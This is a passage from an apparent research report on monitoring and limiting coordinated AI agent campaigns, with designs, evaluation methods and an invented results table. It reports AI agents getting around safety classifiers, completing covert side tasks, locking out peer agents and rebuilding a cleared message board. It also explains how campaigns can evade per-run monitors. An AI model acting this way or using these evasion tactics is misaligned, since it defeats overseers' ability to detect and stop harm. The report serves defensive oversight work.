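Much of the necessary software already exists in ordinary computer security, but investigating alerts takes skilled staff. A developer can monitor its own networks and code repositories, but usually not those of a company that its customers are attacking, so it would depend on reports of such campaigns from victims, cloud providers and other developers.

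### Limits that need no detection

Limiting what agents can do can work even when every run looks harmless. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys ways to do this. Two old security principles are to give an agent only the permissions its task requires and to check every protected action. Permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to someone else, so in the paper's example, an assistant that prepares a report needs separate permissions to read the records, send them to an outside service for processing, share the draft with a reviewing agent and deliver the result.

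Narrow permissions limit what each run can contribute to a campaign, but they must also account for how permissions combine across agents, as in the earlier example where one agent orders payments and another approves them. Zhou and Zhang describe credentials that an agent can pass on only with the same or narrower permissions, so delegation cannot give the agents it starts more authority than it has. This does not help if someone launches two agents separately and gives each a different half of the necessary authority. The payment itself would also need a rule requiring independent people, or agents under independent control, to carry out the two steps.

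Spending caps have a similar problem when they apply to each run separately. A cap of $1,000 per run allows 50 runs to spend $50,000, while a shared cap of $5,000 limits the total for any number of runs. But the shared cap only holds if the system handles simultaneous requests correctly. If ten runs each read a balance of $5,000 and spend $1,000 before it updates, they spend $10,000 in total. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that prevents this by reserving the money against both the individual and shared limits before issuing a single-use credential. Bounded Agents, a system described by Zhou and Zhang, has a guarantee about combined actions that also assumes the system admits them one at a time.

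The same reasoning applies to other resources. If a developer limits all outgoing data from a network to 10 gigabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte file takes 100 days, however many runs share the work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's protections for its model weights include limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access.

Approval is most useful before an irreversible step, such as a payment or a permanent deletion. The person who approves must be independent of the campaign. In the espionage operation, human operators approved each move from one stage of an attack to the next, so also asking the user for approval would not have stopped the attack. The owner of the affected system or data would be a better approver.

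Permissions and approvals also have to remain valid until the action takes effect. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message that an agent has queued. If the recipient's details change or someone withdraws approval before the system sends it, the old approval should no longer count. Shared agents can also make it harder to stop a group. In one scheme Zhou and Zhang describe, an agent that serves several others keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains, so an overseer who cuts off one branch of a campaign may have to check whether shared agents still have authority from another branch.

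The main drawback of limits is that they slow down or block legitimate work. To reduce approval requests, some systems in the survey apply standing rules first and ask the user only about cases the rules do not cover. Others steer the agent towards a plan that needs fewer permissions. These methods depend on a correct description of the task and the dangerous actions, which is difficult to write when what an agent needs becomes clear only as it works.

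Limits also do little when the attacker wants the model's answers themselves. The first copying campaigns had 24,000 accounts, so a cap of 500 exchanges per account would still have let them obtain 12 million. A much lower cap would have disrupted ordinary customers, and the operators could have opened more accounts. A shared limit can be much more effective for agents that can spend money, change files or reach a network, because the developer or the system's owner controls those resources.

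### Which combinations does the evidence favour?

The evidence for the five designs comes from calculations, a few incidents and developers' descriptions of their own systems, not from a test of all five on the same campaigns.

| Design | What it reads | What must be known | Main costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run threshold | One run at a time | How harmless runs score | Reading every run and reviewing flags | Good for openly dangerous actions, as in the OpenAI case; weak for tasks that look legitimate |
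| Running total | Past scores of an account or operator | Who is behind each account | Storing scores; delay before an alarm | Strong in calculations; Anthropic caught some uses of stolen keys only across many requests |
| Grouping by similarity | Content or summaries from many accounts | How much similarity is normal | Storing content, loss of privacy and manual investigation | Clio found several coordinated groups; weak for rare or varied activity |
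| Watching shared resources | Network, login and file records | Normal use, and which run took each action | Security tools and skilled investigators | A correct alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack |
| Limits without detection | Requested actions and remaining budgets | Which actions are dangerous and which runs share a limit | Delays and blocked legitimate work | Sound reasoning and technical designs; little evidence from real campaigns |

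Per-run thresholds and running totals work well together because they detect different campaigns, and using both takes little extra work. In the earlier examples with 25 linked runs, the sum was much better when the evidence was spread evenly, and the single-score threshold was much better when one run contained most of it. An overseer could use both and allow each a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per group, which keeps the combined rate at or below 1%. The pair would detect at least 47% of the evenly spread campaigns, compared with 57% for the sum alone, and at least 68% of the concentrated ones, compared with 74% for the threshold alone. The overseer may therefore detect fewer campaigns of each type than with the method best suited to it, but no longer has to guess how the attacker will divide the work.

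For a developer's own agents, the evidence favours adding shared limits and resource monitoring to this pair. The developer launches the runs, controls the networks and can record which agent started which. Limits also reduce the harm that agents can do before an alarm. In the earlier example, the cumulative sum took an average of 31 runs to detect a weak signal, so a cap of $100 per run would allow average losses of up to $3,100 before the alarm. A shared cap of $1,000 would limit total losses to that amount, even if the alarm never came. The developer would still need the alarm to find the cause and to deal with harm that has no obvious price.

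Grouping by similarity deserves a larger role in monitoring outside customers, because operators can open many accounts and the developer rarely controls the systems they attack. The evidence supports using it, together with links such as shared payment details, to choose what to investigate, but not to ban accounts automatically. Storage under the customer's control seems a reasonable compromise for established organisations, especially against stolen keys. It is weaker for new or unverified customers, who might be running the campaign themselves, and for campaigns that cross several customers. In those cases, a developer that keeps no conversations has to rely more on account checks, retained scores and limits on what its most capable models can do.

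## How should an evaluation with many runs be designed and reported?

To compare these designs fairly, a developer would have to test them all on the same campaigns and count results by campaign. An attack of 25 runs would then count as one detection or one miss, however many of its runs the monitor flagged.

The same runs can give very different figures depending on whether evaluators count turns or whole attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes agents attempting ProgramBench, a set of harmless tasks that involve rebuilding a program without its source code. Anthropic kept its safety classifiers on and had another model, Opus 5, take over after a refusal. Opus 5 completed fewer than 1% of turns, but 72% of the attempts included at least one turn from it.

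The false-alarm rate should be measured per group of runs, as the detection rate is, so the test also needs harmless groups. These should resemble the campaigns in size, timing and type of work. If every campaign has 25 runs and most harmless customers have only one, a monitor can do well by counting runs. In deployment, it would flag every company that uses a coding product with many workers. Good comparison groups include large software projects, nightly checks and the ordinary work of security companies.

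The developer should then set every monitor to the same false-alarm rate, such as 1% of harmless groups. If two monitors work as a pair, the 1% should apply to the pair. The thresholds should be set on one collection of harmless groups and checked on another, because they were chosen to give 1% on the first. The check needs many groups. Three flags among 300 groups are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.9%, while ten among 1,000 narrow the range to between 0.5% and 1.8%.

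### Realistic traffic

The amount of harmless traffic mixed in with a test's campaigns affects the results when the monitor has to work out which runs are linked, because more harmless runs mean more chances of a false match. It also affects them when people review the flags, since reviewers who know that half of the flags are real will confirm one more readily. A realistic test would therefore hide a few campaigns in a large volume of recent, ordinary traffic. If the monitor scores each group of runs separately, the mixture affects neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate.

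The runs should also share whatever they would share in deployment. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that the safety of collaborating agents will depend on the world they share. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on an internal software service, which they could not have done if each run had used its own isolated copy.

Models may behave differently if they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested. They connected such signs to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report*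 (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

This is less of a problem when researchers have told a model to attack, because they have already stated what they want. It is more serious when they are testing whether agents would start a campaign on their own.

### Supplying the links

A test that shows the monitor which runs belong together gives an upper bound on performance in deployment. A monitor with this information can always ignore it, so the best method with it can't do worse than the best method without it. In deployment, the monitor usually has to work out which runs belong together, and mistakes reduce detection.

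For example, in the earlier calculations, adding up the scores of 25 linked runs detected 57% of campaigns, and adding up only nine detected 20%. Suppose a linking method finds all 25 runs in 40% of campaigns and only nine in the rest. The detection rate is then 0.4 × 57% + 0.6 × 20%, or about 35%. A developer should report both 57% and 35%, because the difference shows how much detection could improve with better linking.

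Linking errors also affect false alarms. A method that wrongly links a reseller's customers as one operator creates a harmless group that would not appear in a test with perfect links. The developer should therefore measure false alarms on the groups that the linking method actually forms.

The bound applies only to the campaigns in the test. A more careful attacker could be detected less often, even when the attacker's runs are linked correctly. For a developer's own agents, the bound may be close to real performance, since launch records already show which runs belong to the same job.

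### Harm, delay and the response

A monitor that detects more campaigns can still allow more harm if it detects them later. Suppose one monitor detects 70% of 25-run campaigns, always in the 20th run, and another detects 50%, always in the fifth. If harm accumulates evenly and stops once a campaign is flagged, the first monitor allows 86% of the possible harm (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100%) and the second allows 60%. An evaluation should therefore record how much harm each campaign did before its first flag, in a unit such as money lost or files copied, and include all the harm from campaigns the monitor missed.

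Harm continues while people decide what to do. *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (Policy Tensor, 2026) reports that more than 50 of OpenAI's agents wrote 1,188 messages within an hour of discovering their shared message board. At that pace, a decision that took the full 30 minutes allowed by OpenAI's new limit would come after about 600 messages. Evaluators should measure the time from flag to decision in both minutes and actions. Reviewers should not know which groups are harmful, and most of the flags they see should be false, as in ordinary use.

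The evaluation should continue after the decision, because acting on a flag may not end the campaign. Anderson notes that OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without noticing it, and the agents later built another. He argues that such interruptions favour the most persistent groups, which may also be the best hidden. A red team should therefore be allowed to continue with its remaining runs and accounts, while the evaluators record any further harm.

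One of Anthropic's group experiments was long enough to capture this kind of change. Each group had three agents with instructions to convert the same program into three different languages, and Anthropic followed each group for four hours. In some groups using Mythos models, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. If the researchers had stopped at the lockout, they would have recorded the wrong outcome.

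### Error bars

A detection rate from a limited number of campaigns is an estimate, and the developer should report its uncertainty. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out statistical methods for this, including clustered standard errors, which account for the tendency of results from the same source to be alike. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the naive ones that researchers usually report.

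Runs within a campaign share a plan and often a model, so their results are not independent. Suppose a developer tests 30 campaigns of 25 runs each and the monitor flags 37% of the runs. Treating all 750 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If the flags within each campaign have a correlation of 0.4, the correct standard error is about 5.7 points, and the 95% margin of error widens from about 3.5 points to 11.

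When all campaigns have the same number of runs, the developer can calculate the clustered standard error without estimating the correlation. It works out the share of runs flagged in each campaign, finds the standard deviation of those shares, s, and divides by the square root of the number of campaigns, C:

standard error = s / √C

More runs per campaign make each campaign's share more precise, but they can't replace more campaigns. Each campaign contributes only a single yes or no to the per-campaign detection rate.

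Anthropic already follows this principle in some tests of ability. ProgramBench includes more than 247,000 checks of whether the rebuilt programs work, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its error bars on the variation between the 166 tasks it scored. In the program-conversion experiment, Anthropic counted 120 groups per model rather than 360 agents.

Perfect results also need error bars. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in 30 independent campaigns is (1 − p)^30. This falls to 5% when p is:

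1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

If a monitor catches all 30 campaigns in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is nearly 10%. A monitor with a miss rate that high would still have a 5% chance of a perfect result. Dividing 3 by the number of campaigns approximates the bound, giving 10% here. To bring the bound below 1%, a developer would need 299 campaigns without a miss.

The 30 campaigns must also be independent. If the red team wrote five plans and used each six times, the monitor might catch either all six versions of a plan or none. The test would then contain only five separate trials, and the upper bound would be 45%. More variations on the same plans would hardly help, so a developer should usually spend a limited budget on new plans.

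Comparing monitors can require hundreds of campaigns. A developer that tests two monitors on separate sets of campaigns would need about 385 campaigns per monitor to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 50% one at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both monitors on the same campaigns usually reduces this number, because differences in difficulty between campaigns then affect both monitors.

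### How strong should the red team be?

A weak red team makes safeguards look better than they are. Some of its campaigns may fail even without a monitor, because the agents refuse the task, misunderstand one another or lack the skill to finish it. The developer should first run each campaign without intervention and calculate the detection rate only for those that succeed. It should also use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or it may credit the monitor for preventing harm that the model's training prevented.

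A campaign may also require skills that tests of single agents don't measure. In another experiment, Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models only 17% to 36%. A red team built on one of the weaker models might fail because its agents couldn't combine what they knew, and a developer could mistake that failure for good security.

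The red team therefore has to keep up with the models the developer deploys. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A good result against a red team using last year's model provides little evidence about Mythos 5.1.

An unrealistically strong red team can lead a developer to create unnecessary work for reviewers. Suppose the team knows the exact threshold and the score of every run, which few real attackers would. The developer might respond by lowering the threshold until the monitor flags 5% of harmless groups instead of 1%. With a million harmless groups a month, reviewers would have to check 40,000 more false flags. A very strong team is still useful for finding weaknesses, especially when failure would be catastrophic, but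 its results describe a near-worst case.

It is best to report results for red teams with different levels of knowledge about the monitoring. One team might know only that monitoring exists, another might know how the monitor works, and a third might also see its scores. The developer can then decide which attackers it needs to guard against, and readers can judge whether they agree. A developer should assume that its own agents have considerable inside knowledge, because they may be able to read the developer's code and documents.

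### What current system cards measure

In August 2026, Anderson counted only two multi-agent evaluations in system cards, but he seems to have missed at least one. A June table by R&D World (2026), based partly on Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives multi-agent scores for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% with a single agent and 93.3% with several.

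Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 reports that a team of ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 points above the best single agent, and worked up to 5.9 times as fast. On ProgramBench, five agents reached 60% in less than half the time one agent needed. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly reports that five agents worked twice as fast as one.

These results matter for safety because a faster group leaves less time for humans to decide what to do. But they measure what groups can do, not whether a monitor would catch them doing harm. The September card's alignment assessment, which tests for misaligned behaviour, lists no test of group behaviour.

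November's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 seems to go further. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses one section of the card's alignment assessment under the heading "The Anti-Swarm". This suggests that Anthropic now examines how its models behave in groups. However, even a thorough test of whether agents join a harmful group would not measure how often monitors detect such a group.

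The July and September cards also report misbehaviour that Anthropic found by monitoring its internal use, including attempts to get around safety classifiers. They report it in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses). If a job takes 100 completions, up to 1% of jobs could be affected, or far fewer if the incidents cluster in a few jobs. The number of affected jobs, and how many of them shared an aim, would be more informative.

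Campaign tests could build on Anthropic's group tests. In one arrangement, a lead agent starts other agents, each of which receives only the lead's instructions, not the original task. According to Anderson, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used a similar arrangement, in which Claude divided the work into harmless-looking parts and other Claude agents carried them out. A developer could give the lead agent a harmful aim in a sealed environment, run harmless projects with the same arrangement, and apply the developer's monitors to both.

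### A model results table

Suppose a developer creates 60 campaigns, each with its own plan and 25 runs from different accounts. Each campaign tries to copy 10,000 invented customer records, and all 60 succeed when nobody intervenes. The developer compares a per-run threshold with two versions of a monitor that adds up scores across linked runs. The developer gives one version the correct links between runs, and the other has to find them. The developer sets all thresholds with a target of falsely flagging 1% of harmless groups. The red team knows how the monitors work but can't see their scores. The figures in this table are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

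| Measure | Per-run threshold | Summed scores, links supplied | Summed scores, links found by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless groups flagged, of 1,000 | 9 (0.5–1.7%) | 11 (0.6–2.0%) | 12 (0.7–2.1%) |
| Harmful runs flagged, of 1,500 | 21 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Campaigns flagged, of 60 | 15 (16–37%) | 36 (47–71%) | 24 (29–53%) |
| Average records copied before the first flag | 8,250 | 7,600 | 8,800 |
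| Median time from flag to decision | 20 minutes | 90 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Campaigns that reviewers decided to stop | 12 | 30 | 16 |
| Campaigns that actually stopped | 4 | 27 | 12 |
| Average records copied by the end | 9,600 | 8,650 | 9,500 |

The first line shows that the comparison is fair, because all three false-alarm rates are close to 1% and the differences between them are well within the error bars. If one monitor had flagged 40 harmless groups, the developer would have had to raise that monitor's threshold before comparing anything else.

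On the second line, the per-run threshold flags only 1.4% of harmful runs. If runs were independent, about 30% of campaigns would be detected at this rate. The third line shows 25% of campaigns detected, partly because the 21 flags fall in only 15 campaigns.

In the third line, the summed scores detect 60% of campaigns when the developer supplies the correct links and 40% when the monitor has to find them. A developer monitoring outside customers should use 40% as its estimate and treat 60% as the upper bound.

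The difference between 24 detections and 15 could be due to chance. Suppose both methods flag the same six campaigns, the summed scores alone flag another 18, and the per-run threshold alone flags another nine. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to nine would occur about 12% of the time. Using both methods would flag 33 campaigns but could nearly double the false alarms.

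The fourth line counts all 10,000 records for each missed campaign. The per-run threshold catches fewer campaigns than the summed scores with links found by the monitor, but it catches them earlier, after an average of 3,000 records instead of 7,000. Its average over all campaigns is therefore 550 records lower. With 60 campaigns, this difference is at most about 1.3 standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that the per-run threshold limits harm better.

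Reviewers take longer over summed scores (fifth line) because they have to read many runs instead of one. They also fail to recognise some of the flagged campaigns (sixth line). When the monitor has found the links itself, they decide to stop only 16 of the 24, perhaps because unrelated runs in the group make the harmful ones harder to understand.

The seventh line shows a weakness in the per-run threshold. Reviewers decide to stop 12 campaigns but stop only four, because they suspend the account with the flagged run and the other accounts keep running. Reviewers see more of the accounts with linked groups, so they stop 12 of 16 campaigns with the monitor's links and 27 of 30 with the correct links.

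The per-run threshold has lost its advantage on the last line. By the end, attackers have copied an average of 9,600 records under the per-run threshold and 9,500 under the summed scores with links found by the monitor. This gap is smaller than the standard error of either average, so the test can't show which method is better. Attackers took about 95% of the records under both methods, even though one method detected 40% of the campaigns.
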